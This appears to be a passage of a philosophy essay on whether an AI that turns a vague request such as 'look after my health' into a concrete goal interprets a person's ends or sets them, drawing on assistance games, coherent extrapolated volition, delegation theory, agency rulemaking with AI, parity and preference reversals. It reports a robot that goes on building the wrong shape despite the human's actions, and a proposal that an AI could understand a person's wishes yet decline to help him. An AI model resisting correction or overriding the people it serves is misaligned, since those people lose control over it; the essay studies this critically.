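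This is good evidence that an AI can work out a detailed end that nobody has described to it, but in this case there was a plan to work out. When Laidlaw and colleagues recorded people building, to learn how players behave, they showed each builder the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the game and hid it from the human who was assisting. The patient's case is different because nobody can show her a blueprint of her health.

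They also suggest training chatbots with two other language models. One would play a user with a written task, and the other would judge at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had completed it. That could work well if the task were to write a computer program that has to pass certain tests. But if the task were "look after my health," the judge would have to decide what counted as completing it, and the chatbot would learn to satisfy the judge's specification.

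*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) drops the assumption that people always want the same thing. The human and the assistant play many rounds, and the human's preference can change from one round to the next. The assistant sees her actions and the resulting reward, but never her preference. The patient could want more years of life in March and better quality of life in June, but she would still want something definite in each month.

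A more troubling result concerns an AI that starts out confident and wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the shape the human wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block either at the side or on top. If the robot assumes she is building efficiently on her own, it considers a side block twice as likely if she wants the first shape than if she wants the other, so placing one doubles the odds of the right shape. But if the robot began 75 percent sure of the wrong shape, those odds rise only from 1:3 to 2:3, and it goes on to complete the wrong one. Putting the block on top would also start the wrong shape, so nothing she does at that point will stop the robot.

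Lazarski and Fisac show that, for a certain class of games, the robot can solve this problem by assuming that she chose her action partly to inform it. One action is then enough for the robot to learn which shape she wants. This would make an AI much easier to correct, but it requires her to know which shape she wants, since otherwise she has nothing to signal.

### What people would want if they knew more

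Behavior is a poor guide to what people want when they are mistaken about the facts. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B would go against his decision but follow his volition, which is what he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI acting on behalf of humanity should aim at volition in this sense, meaning whatever people would wish for "if we knew more," could think faster and were "more the people we wished we were." For one patient, the AI would work out what she would want if she understood both treatments and had thought hard about them. An AI that followed the answer would be interpreting what she wants at her best, rather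 than going by what she did when she was tired.

But someone has to say what "at her best" means. Philosophers call a description of this better-placed person an idealization, and the interpretive view faces a problem if choosing one amounts to choosing the patient's ends. It hardly does in Fred's case, because he already wants the diamond and is wrong about where it is, much as the man with the petrol wants gin and mistakes the petrol for it.

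The patient's hip is a harder case. Suppose that with all the medical information, she would rate life after treatment A at 0.6, which makes B better. Suppose also that after five years of living with the hip, she would be used to it and rate that life at 0.69, which makes A slightly better. The informed patient and the experienced patient both know more than she does now, so "if we knew more" doesn't determine which rating to use. An AI designer who chooses between these idealizations therefore also chooses her treatment.

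The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar shift in theories of rational choice. Some philosophers count only the desires a person would still have if she were well informed and calm, which stays fairly close to Hume. If they also discard desires that are objectionable in themselves, they need a standard that doesn't come from what she wants. The encyclopedia also reports Worsnip's worry that accounts based on an ideally coherent person may include values of this kind without acknowledging it. Yudkowsky's phrase about being "more the people we wished we were" seems open to the same worry. The patient may wish she were less afraid of dying, but an AI would have to decide how much less afraid to make the imaginary version of her.

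The more an idealization changes a person, the less its results look like an interpretation of what that person wants. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a mathematical simulation eventually dies out. If enough learning could turn the hunter into someone like the scientist, an AI might satisfy the hunter's extrapolated volition by telling him whether the simulation dies out. He would have little reason to recognize that as his own wish.

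Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. In his formula, people's wishes are "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated," so the patient could choose her own idealization. If she says, "Go by what I'd think after living with it," the AI doesn't have to choose. But most patients have never thought about how they want to be idealized. To find out what she would wish if she did think about it, the AI would first have to idealize her, which raises the same problem again.

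The formula also applies only where the extrapolation converges, and this restriction is more useful. An AI could try several reasonable idealizations and rely on whatever they agree about. They would all reject treatment C, with its 8 years at a quality of 0.5, so the designer's choice of idealization doesn't affect that result. They disagree about A and B, so choosing an idealization in that case means choosing part of her end, unless something she already wants favors one idealization over the others.

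### Delegating to an imperfect interpreter

Like a translation, an AI's specification may be worth having even if it contains mistakes. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should delegate to an agent whose values differ from hers. They weigh the difference in values against the agent's reach (the range of decisions it can access) and the accuracy of its beliefs.

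In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she expects to get 2. Her agent Bob can learn one value that isn't in the box before deciding whether to open it. If he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her expected payoff to about 2.33. But Bob's own payoff is hers plus 4 or hers minus 3, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens bad boxes and leaves good ones shut. Letting him decide therefore gives her an expected payoff of about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If his values were a little closer to hers, she would do better to let him decide.

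Herrmann and colleagues distinguish delegating some decisions from delegating all of them. Delegating one kind of decision can be rational even when the agent's values are fairly different from the person's, as long as the agent knows enough more than she does or can reach better options. To be willing to delegate every decision, she needs an agent that is almost perfectly aligned with her. If she learned exactly what it believed and valued, she would have to adopt its preferences between actions. So the patient might sensibly let an AI choose her blood-pressure tablets but not make all her decisions.

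This helps the interpretive view by allowing for imperfect interpretation. But the model assumes that Alice has a single utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and that she maximizes its expected value. Herrmann and colleagues admit that real people and AI systems rarely fit this assumption, but defend the model as a benchmark, arguing that if delegating everything is risky even for ideal agents, it will be riskier for real ones. This defense is fair when the patient has values that the AI might get wrong. But if she has no preference between A and B and isn't indifferent either, there is no number for what she loses when the AI picks B, so she can't use the model to decide whether to delegate that choice.

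Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make a more practical proposal in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, under which the AI wouldn't have to infer everything. They classify tasks partly by how much success depends on preference. For a highly subjective task, such as designing a compelling logo, they expect that a human will typically have to specify the values and give feedback over several rounds. They also want AI agents to notice ambiguous requests and check with a human before going ahead. If "look after my health" is subjective in this sense, they would presumably want the AI to ask the patient before choosing A or B.

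### Something to be faithful to

BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* explains the assistance game by starting from a human who "has preferences about the future" and acts roughly in accordance with them. On this account, the difficulty is that our objectives are in us and not in the machines. Better inference might give the machines access to them. A skilled translator might likewise make out a smudged letter, but no amount of skill would help if the client hadn't decided what to write.

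The interpretive view therefore requires that, before the AI starts, the patient's wants and commitments already favor one version of her health over the others, whether or not she could say which. Otherwise the AI has nothing to interpret faithfully. This leaves open how often they do favor one version, and whether her answers to an AI reveal a preference or help to create one.

The update won't reliably show when the assumption is false. Suppose the patient has no view about A and B, and refused the heart drug because she had slept badly and was sick of tablets. The AI would still become 80 percent confident that she wanted quality-adjusted years and recommend B, by the same reasoning it would use for a patient who had wanted B all along.

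## The case that nothing worth keeping is lost

If the patient really had no view about treatments A and B, and the AI set part of her end by choosing B, she may still have lost nothing. Some would argue that humans have never separated choosing ends from finding means, and have always let others do some of the choosing. Others would argue that having good ends matters more than setting them herself.

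### Dewey on ends that change during the search for means

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American philosopher John Dewey argued against separating choosing ends from choosing means. He held that people start with an "end-in-view," a provisional idea of what they want, which guides their search for means. They revise it as they learn what they would have to do or give up to achieve it, and what else would result. Until they know these things, he thought, they can't sensibly judge how much the end is worth.

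Dewey illustrated this with a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners touch the pigs, scorch their fingers and lick them, and so discover roast pork. After that, whenever they want pork, they build a house, shut pigs in it and set it on fire. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means.

Patients revise their ends in a similar way. Someone may ask for a new hip because she wants to walk in the hills again, then learn that the operation requires months of exercises and carries some risk of death, and decide that being able to reach the shops is enough. Her surgeon told her only about means, but she went home with a different idea of what being healthy means for her. If Dewey is right, people rarely settle their ends before looking for means, and it would be unwise for them to do so.

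This is a good objection to the division of labor, but a weaker argument for letting an AI do the specifying. For Dewey, the person who learns the cost also revises the end. If an AI learns that the operation is risky and quietly drops hill walking from its specification, the end has changed but the patient hasn't learned anything. If, as his account suggests, people find out what they want partly by looking for ways to get it, an AI that does all the looking could harm them by taking away many of their chances to find out.

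### Relying on specialists

People already depend on others for much of the work of specifying their ends. In *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram says that people who enter a specialized field absorb its vocabulary and standards, and come to want things that outsiders can't understand. Since so many people now specialize, "everyone is everybody else's client." They rely on specialists whose work they can't assess and whose standards they don't share.

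A surgeon may call a hip replacement a success because the joint is firmly fixed and free of infection, while the patient calls it a failure because she still can't kneel in her garden. She probably couldn't have questioned the surgeon's standard before the operation, because she didn't know what it was.

Lumsden and Ulatowski, in *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment*, discuss the book in which Millgram developed this idea. The book's title plays on the Enlightenment, when thinkers urged people to think for themselves instead of deferring to religious authority. Millgram thinks that extreme specialization has made people defer again, this time to specialists. On his account, when a specialist tells an outsider what she ought to do, the word "ought" signals that there is a good argument for doing it, without giving her the argument, which she couldn't follow anyway. A patient whose AI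 tells her she ought to have treatment B would therefore be deferring to it as people already defer to specialists.

Lumsden and Ulatowski accept the main idea but question how isolated specialists are from one another. They point out that one person can belong to several specialisms. For instance, a surgeon who has also trained in rehabilitation could warn the patient about kneeling. An AI with some grasp of many fields might do the same.

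Millgram, however, calls the way people manage the present situation "pure improvisation" and says that nobody has begun to think about how to do it well. If he is right, an AI that specifies what health means for the patient may not take away anything she had. But it doesn't follow that what she had was good enough, or that extending the same arrangement to more of her life would be wise.

### How an agency decides what "safe" means

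Government agencies are the closest precedent, because they have long specified vague ends on behalf of people who can't easily refuse the result. Suppose a legislature requires railroads to use "safe" tank cars for chlorine and leaves the details to an agency. Engineers estimate that thicker steel would cost $300 million and prevent 20 deaths, or $15 million for each death prevented. The agency would require the thicker steel if its limit were $20 million per death prevented, but not if it were $10 million. Better engineering could improve the estimate of 20 deaths, but it wouldn't settle which limit counts as safe. The agency also has to decide whether to count injuries and the fear felt by people living beside the track.

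Richardson, whose account of specification came up earlier, took up this problem in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002). According to the political theorist William Galston, the book refutes the "naive view" that legislatures delegate only narrow technical questions of means. Someone could conclude that the division of labor broke down in government long ago and that democracy survived.

Richardson himself is more worried. He thinks rule by unelected officials can become domination, and he asks how citizens can still govern themselves when they need these officials' expertise. He answers that citizens have to reason together about the ends of policy, and that this has to continue inside the agencies after the legislature votes. He doesn't think they can rely on cost-benefit analysis or similar methods to settle their differences, but he hopes that people who disagree deeply about ends can reach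 a principled compromise. The people beside the track might at first want no chlorine trains, and the shippers might want no new rules. After hearing each other out, both might come to care mainly about keeping the trains away from schools and hospitals.

The legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld criticized a similar hope in *The Limits of Deliberation About the Public's Values* (2021), his review of a book by Blake Emerson, who also wants agencies to deliberate about values with the public. In *The Values of the Administrative State* (2021), Emerson summarizes the criticism as being that he is too optimistic about the public's ability to take part, administrators' competence to reason about social values and courts' power to police that reasoning. Seidenfeld was not writing about Richardson, but at least the doubt about public participation seems to apply to Richardson as well, because few people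 who live near a railroad will read several hundred pages about steel.

If Seidenfeld is right, agencies may already be setting ends with little involvement from citizens. A defender of AI could then say that an AI would be no worse. But that would mean the loss predates AI, and people who mind it would have reason to reform the agencies as well as to be careful with AI.

### Rules drafted by AI

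Agencies have started to bring AI into this work. In January 2026, ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that had not yet been published.

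The presenter gave Gemini only the keywords of a topic, much as the patient typed only "look after my health." The resulting document resembled a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation itself. The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into the preambles of such documents "word salad." But the preamble is where an agency explains its reasons, including why it drew the line between safe and unsafe where it did. The AI has specified something if officials accept whatever line comes with the draft, but not if they decide on the line themselves and Gemini only writes it up. ProPublica's reporting confirms the plan and one draft, but not which of these happened.

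Either way, someone remains legally responsible. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a federal court's decision in May about grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency had given ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI," meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive and impactful experience." Its entire analysis of a study of the plastics industry's influence on city policy was "#DEI." The department adopted the answers, and the government canceled more than 1,400 grants. The government's lawyers argued that the chatbot had only provided context, but the court held that the classifications were the government's own, since officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and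 set the criterion.

So courts can hold officials accountable for what an AI specifies, as they do when a junior employee writes a bad rule. However, the staff members had not decided that a welcoming whaling museum counted as DEI before ChatGPT gave that answer and they adopted it. A person can therefore be responsible for a specification without having thought about it. In medicine, *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) adds that it is harder to say who is accountable for an error when several AI agents have contributed to a decision.

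The speed of AI drafting weakens the precedent further. A complex federal rule can take months or years to write, and although much of that time is probably wasted, some of it lets officials change their minds. An official who spends a year on tank cars may learn that evacuations frighten people more than she expected. She is less likely to learn this from checking a draft produced in 20 minutes. One Transportation employee thought the presenter imagined a future in which staff would "proofread this machine product." In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, a technology chief at the department says that with humans in the loop, "your human will always be your limiting factor." He was talking about checks on trucking companies, but people who want rules quickly could say the same about writing them.

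AI can also repeat one specification on a much larger scale. If a thousand doctors have different ideas of health, some patients like ours will get treatment A and others B, and a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can find another doctor. If all thousand use a model that favors quality of life, nearly everyone gets B. This has advantages, because similar patients get similar treatment and one model is easier to correct than a thousand doctors. But it may also change what patients and doctors think health is. Ranisch and Salloch point out that mechanical ventilation changed how people understood life and death, and they expect that networks of AI agents could change medical morality too.

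Officials also share a good deal with the people they regulate. They ride the same trains, and they know from experience what it is like to be afraid or hurt. An AI may have read far more about railroad accidents than any of them, but it doesn't ride the trains. But this difference can be overstated. Millgram describes specialists as "logical aliens" to one another, and an official who has spent thirty years working on tank cars may have an idea of safety that the people beside the track wouldn't recognize. Those people might find it easier to deal with an AI that can explain the issue in ordinary language.

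The biggest difference may be in how people can contest the result. Even when an AI has written the draft, a federal agency generally has to publish the proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones, and people can then challenge the rule in court. But the law professor Bridget Dooling argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that challengers may not have the facts they need. To object that an agency used AI improperly, they have to know which rules it used AI for, but agencies don't tell them and readers can't reliably detect AI use. Courts also tend to presume that officials have done their work properly.

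Dooling thinks that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking, but that "policy decisions are human terrain." She also concedes part of the argument from precedent. The public usually hasn't known which officials worked on a rule, or whether an interest group supplied the wording, and agencies already pay contractors to write rules. She says this secrecy might have been acceptable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing, but that AI completely undermines that assumption.

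The Transportation Department's deputy secretary says that AI also helps staff digest the tens of thousands of comments that complex rules attract (Smith, 2026, *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*). This could help officials take more of them into account. But if an AI summarizes a comment about fear of evacuation as one about cost, officials may never learn what the objection was.

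The precedent therefore carries over only in part. Legal accountability seems to carry over fairly well, but the opportunities to revise and contest a specification look weaker. A patient at home is worse off than the people beside the track, because nobody has to publish the AI's specification of her health or answer her comments on it.

### Machines that judge which ends are worth having

A defender of AI may not need the precedent if an AI can choose better ends than people do. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that machines should reason about which ends to have as well as how to achieve them. They welcome Russell's proposal that machines should learn what humans want, but they think it does not go far enough. If humans wanted something pointless, a machine built to his design would help them get it, and they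 don't think that machine would really be intelligent. They want machines to respond to "normative reasons," the considerations that make an end worth adopting, whether or not anyone already wants it.

The philosophers Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, give the example of Ebenezer, who is obsessed with money and neglects his relationships and other interests. His preferences are consistent, so an AI that follows preferences in the economist's sense would help him get richer. An AI built on Aristotle's model of rationality would take his true objective to be the right amount of money, handled well and compatible with the rest of a good human life, rather than assume that whatever he wants is good for him.

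This approach might help with open choices, which the interpretive view couldn't settle. Sparks and Wright accept that people's deepest concerns are "significantly underspecified." If the patient's own wants don't favor A or B, facts about what makes a human life go well might favor one of them. But those facts might not favor either treatment, because nine active years and twelve slower ones could both be good ways to end a life. The AI would then still be making an open choice, even if it knew everything about the good life.

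Sparks and Wright take seriously the worry that such an AI would push humans aside. They distinguish interpreting a person's objectives from helping to achieve them. They say it may be reasonable to give Ebenezer complete authority over how the AI interprets his objectives, but not over how it assists him. So an AI could understand him correctly and still decline to help.

They also argue that the AI would have to keep learning from people. Human virtues consist partly of feelings that only humans can have, and those feelings are the main evidence about which actions are virtuous. A compassionate person notices that someone is grieving and knows how to comfort him, which a callous person may not. An AI trying to learn what compassion requires therefore couldn't ignore what people do and believe, even if those people often act foolishly.

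Sparks and Wright admit that this doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism. Ebenezer may have a right to be wrong about his own good, and it isn't enough that he would consent to interference if he were wiser. Reasonable people also disagree about what a good life is. Sparks and Wright suggest that a thinner account, such as John Stuart Mill's liberalism, might be enough. The AI would then defer to people about their own good unless their choices would harm others.

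A thin account of the good makes the proposal more acceptable but less useful to the patient. Neither treatment A nor treatment B harms anyone else, so under the thin account the AI should defer to her preference, but she doesn't have one. A fuller account might determine which treatment the AI should choose, but it would bring back the paternalism.

### Deferring on moral questions

Philosophers have debated whether people should simply accept the moral judgment of someone who is a better judge of right and wrong. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. A reliable friend tells her that it is, and she believes the friend without thinking about it further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she doesn't understand why. She couldn't explain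 it or work out what to do in a new case, such as whether she may wear leather. Hills thinks that acting well requires this understanding, so people have good reason to work moral questions out for themselves, though they can still ask for advice and think about it.

In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch imagines noticing that he tends to support his country's wars at first and regret it later, while a friend usually judges them correctly from the start. When the next war comes, Enoch thinks he should defer to the friend. If he relies on his own judgment instead, he is more likely to support a wrongful war, and other people will be harmed. He accepts that there may be something less than ideal about deferring, but he doesn't think that justifies putting others at greater risk.

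Enoch's argument fits the tank car case better than the hip case. If officials insist on their own idea of safety when they have a more reliable adviser, people beside the track may die. The patient takes most of the risk herself, so she wouldn't wrong anyone by relying on her own judgment. Hills's argument fits the patient better, although Hills was writing about morality, not about how to spend one's last years. If the patient understands why walking matters to her, she can also decide what to do when her eyesight fails, whereas if she has only the AI's verdict in favor of B, she will have to ask it again.

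Both philosophers' examples also include a way to tell who is reliable, which the patient may lack. Enoch can compare his friend's past judgments with the conclusions he reached later. The patient could follow the AI's advice on small matters for a while and see whether she comes to agree with it. The result would be useful evidence, unless the AI had also changed the standards she judges by.

### When choosing is part of a good life

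Even a perfectly reliable AI might leave something out, because being able to choose one's ends may be part of a good life, as being able to walk may be part of health. If so, a person would be missing something if someone else had picked her ends, even if those ends were excellent and her life otherwise went well.

Sparks and Wright give some support to this reply. They describe Emma, a romantic who does whatever moves her and rarely thinks about what being a good person means. On their Aristotelian model, she would fall short even if she always did outwardly what a virtuous person would do, because she also has to act for the right reasons, which requires reflection. So an AI that gave Emma good ends without getting her to think about them couldn't give her a fully good life. They suggest it should teach her about virtue and good reasons for action. By the same standard, an AI that judged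 B to be better for the patient should help her see why, rather than just arrange it.

The reply doesn't establish how much choosing is worth. Suppose the AI would pick ends worth 10 to the patient, and she would pick ends worth 8. If choosing them herself adds 3, she does better to choose, by 11 to 10, but if it adds only 1, she does better to let the AI choose, by 10 to 9.

To use this comparison on a real patient, someone would need a measure of how good her ends are that didn't simply come from the AI. They would also need to know whether every choice adds value or only the major ones do, since she may care a lot about choosing between A and B and not at all about choosing her breakfast. And they would need to know whether the value of choosing is independent of how good the ends are. Choosing may be worth less when it leads to terrible ends, as with someone who chooses an addiction,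 or more when people learn from their mistakes.

Surveys could show how patients feel years after making such choices or leaving them to an AI, but not how much weight those feelings deserve. Deciding how much choosing adds is also part of specifying a good life. If the patient leaves that decision to the AI too, and it decides that choosing adds 1 rather than 3, it will conclude that she should let it choose.

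## Where the content of a specification comes from

An AI can interpret the patient's idea of health only if she already favors one version of it. If she doesn't, whatever the AI adds has to come from somewhere other than her. People who think an AI sets ends and people who think it interprets them disagree largely about how often patients have no such preference. Even someone who thinks the patient loses nothing by letting the AI choose might want to know whose idea of health she would be getting.

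### When neither treatment is better

Suppose the patient has read about treatments A and B and thought about them for a week, and she still can't say which is better for her. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang describes three common explanations of such cases. Epistemicists think that one option must be better, or the two exactly equal, but that the patient can't tell which. Incomparabilists think that no comparison between them is true, so she couldn't rank them even if she knew everything. Others think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that in this case it is neither true nor false that A is better than B.

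All three explanations assume that if two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang rejects this and proposes a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par." Two things are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo might be on a par in creativity.

This sounds a lot like a tie, so in *Hard Choices* (2017) Chang uses a test called the small-improvement argument to tell the two apart. In the patient's case, A+ is treatment A with one extra month of life, and the argument goes as follows.

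1. A is neither better nor worse for her health than B.
2. A+ is better for her health than A.
3. A+ is not better for her health than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B. Step 3 says it isn't, so A and B are not equally good.
5. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to it.

Chang's own example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. Someone may find neither tastier, and still not prefer the pie to the sorbet after adding whipped cream, even though she prefers the pie with cream to the pie without. If the cream makes too little difference to notice, she can add more. Likewise, the patient can consider six extra months instead of one. Thirty extra years would presumably make A better, so options can stay on a par through some improvements but not all, whereas even the slightest improvement would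 break a tie.

Quality-adjusted years leave no room for such a range. An extra month only lowers the rating at which A overtakes B from 0.675 to about 0.670. An AI that calculates this way will almost always report a winner, whether or not she has one. Chang thinks many values have no common unit, and that if so, models based on quality-adjusted years are at best inaccurate pictures of what the options are worth. She doesn't conclude that such options can't be compared. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly adds more to a person's life.

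An epistemicist can reply that the patient's judgments in steps 1 and 3 only show that she is unsure. Chang answers that people have authority over some comparisons, such as which dessert tastes better to them now. She extends this to a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, and who can judge that neither is less painful to her. The argument is convincing for desserts, since the person has just tasted both. It is less convincing for the hip patient, who has never lived with the outcome of A and may be unable to choose because she doesn't know what it is like.

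Chang also argues that people need only practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act on given what is at stake. Someone on the way to work can be certain enough that she turned off the kitchen lights, but she would need far more confidence that she hadn't left a baby in a hot car. By that standard, the patient can be certain enough that neither treatment is better. Chang concedes that this is harder when the stakes are higher, and the patient's stakes are extremely high.

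Some philosophers accept the small-improvement argument but not parity. To show that such options are still comparable, Chang adds the chaining argument. It starts with a version of B that gives the patient only one good year, which is clearly worse than A, and lengthens that time a day at a time until the treatment becomes B. If no change that small can make two comparable treatments incomparable, A and B must be comparable too. Elson (2014) replies in *Heaps and Chains* that this is probably a version of the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Boot rejects the premise about small changes and agrees with the philosopher Joseph Raz that the small-improvement argument is evidence that the options are incomparable.

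Whoever wins this dispute, an AI that has to specify the patient's health is in much the same position. If A and B are on a par, or incomparable, or a vague case, the AI can't discover that one of them is what "health" really required. The epistemicist view is the only one that leaves something to discover. The dispute matters more for how to choose. Chang argues that if such cases were just vague, it would always be rational to settle them any way one liked, and a designer who believed this could let the AI toss a coin. Ethicists at the University of Oxford who apply parity to medical disputes, for instance between relieving suffering and supporting life, conclude that it still makes sense to think hard and choose actively instead of leaving it to chance.

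What is better for the patient can also differ from what she wants. The treatments may be on a par for her health while she badly wants the longer life, perhaps because her mother died young, and the AI can then follow that preference. Or one treatment may be better for her although she has no preference. So parity makes open choices likely, but it doesn't prove that any particular patient faces one.

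### Reasons that leave a decision unsettled

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, applies this philosophy to AI systems that advise people. Reasons underdetermine a decision when they establish neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. In one example Kozlovski collects, which is very close to the hip patient's choice, a person can have an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain, or forgo it and have a shorter life without pain. Kozlovski also cites Raz's belief that people usually have several options, any of which they could reasonably choose or avoid. Kozlovski concludes that such decisions are common, but calls for case studies to establish how common they are in the use of AI.

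"Meaningful human control" is a standard for AI systems that grew out of debates about autonomous weapons. It requires, among other things, that a system respond to the relevant human reasons. One proposal for meeting this requirement gives each reason a "proximity value" so that the system can rank them. Kozlovski objects that this may mean inventing a unit that doesn't exist. Suppose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages and their commander has to decide between negotiating and punishing them. A programmer could assign numbers to justice, deterrence and reconciliation, and calculate the best response. Kozlovski finds this absurd because several responses may be acceptable, and no calculation will show that one is best, even with more data or computing power.

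Explanations get harder to give as well. Kozlovski imagines an AI meal planner that picks a banana over a pear for dessert because the banana is creamy. The user asks whether creaminess is better than the pear's sweetness. The planner replies that it isn't, and that it picked the banana simply because it is creamy. The user is baffled, since this explains why a banana is a good choice but not why the planner chose it over the pear. Similarly, an AI could truthfully tell the patient that it recommended B because B would let her walk. If she asked why walking counted for more than three years of life, there might be no answer.

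Kozlovski suspects that people will then go along with the machine. If both options are reasonable, the person sees no error in the recommendation and has little reason to contest it. Over time, the decisions feel less like hers. This is plausible, though Kozlovski offers it as a risk, not an experimental finding.

Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, find the same difficulty at an earlier stage, when developers decide what a system is for. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where the environment has features the system must learn to behave well, from normative indeterminacy, where no prior standard or consensus exists, so the specification is incomplete however much the system learns. They argue that work on "value alignment," which aims to build systems that learn human values, assumes that a precise description of those values already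 exists or that a machine could discover it.

Dobbe and colleagues trace this assumption to epistemicism, citing as an example Russell's proposal that machines learn human preferences from behavior. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, who was willing to bet that a mathematical law governs who and what people care about. Designers who think this way respond to vagueness by collecting more data on preferences. Dobbe and colleagues contrast them with critics who think that no scheme can capture all human values and tend to reject a system outright. A third group thinks that communities fix the meanings of words like "fair" by agreement, and looks for definitions that produce equitable results.

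Dobbe and colleagues think each approach deals with only part of the problem. They borrow parity from Chang but apply it to groups, where the people affected have different interests and unequal power. A single patient who can't rank A and B has run out of reasons, but a hospital's patients may disagree about the ranking even though each has a definite view. A hospital that treats this disagreement as an open choice and lets its AI settle it may be overruling half its patients.

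### Preferences that depend on the question

Philosophers can show that there might be no fact about a person's end for an AI to find, and psychologists have studied what happens when someone asks her anyway. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose one bet from each of several pairs. Each pair had one bet with a good chance of a small win and another with a smaller chance of a large win. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, so it was worth $3.95 on average. The riskier bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, so it was worth $3.94.

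After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets again one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safer bet should presumably ask more for it. But 127 of the students, or 73 percent, put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Across all the students, the long shot got the higher price in about 83 percent of such pairs.

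Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because the opposite reversal was rare. Of the 173 students, 144 never chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safer bet. The students also didn't seem indifferent between the bets. When they rated the strength of each preference, 65 percent never used the rating "slight." Their preferences were about as strong in the pairs where they reversed themselves as in the others.

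Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the result to how people work out their answers. When people name a price for a bet, they start with the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the odds matter more.

An obvious objection is that the students were playing with imaginary money. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets for real on a roulette wheel. They went through the choices and the prices three times each, and before each final answer the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones. They still asked more for the long shot in about 56 percent of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino too. For one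 pair of bets, 87 percent of the gamblers who chose the safer one asked a higher price for the other.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* recounts how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit preference reversals. They still found the reversals after controlling for thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments. One possible flaw was that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly, so economists ran the new study.

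These reversals also occur without gambling. Slovic reports a study in which people could have $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74 percent took the earlier payment. When asked how much cash now would be worth as much as each payment, 75 percent valued the later one more. Asking for an amount of money seems to make people give more weight to the size of the payments.

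If the same thing happens with years of life, an AI could get either treatment as the answer, depending on how it asks. Asked to choose, the patient might think about stairs and pick B. Asked how many years in the condition B offers would be worth as much to her as A, she might start from A's 12, subtract two for the hip and say ten, which favors A because B offers only nine. None of these experiments was about health, so this is a guess, but an AI that asked only one of the questions would not find out whether her answer depended on the question.

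### Stable values, badly measured

Slovic uses a story about three baseball umpires to describe what such results might mean. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research best fits the third umpire, meaning that people often construct their preferences while answering. On the rival reading, which fits the first umpire, people already have values and report them with some error. Conflicting answers then don't show that people lack values, just as conflicting thermometer readings don't show that a patient has no temperature.

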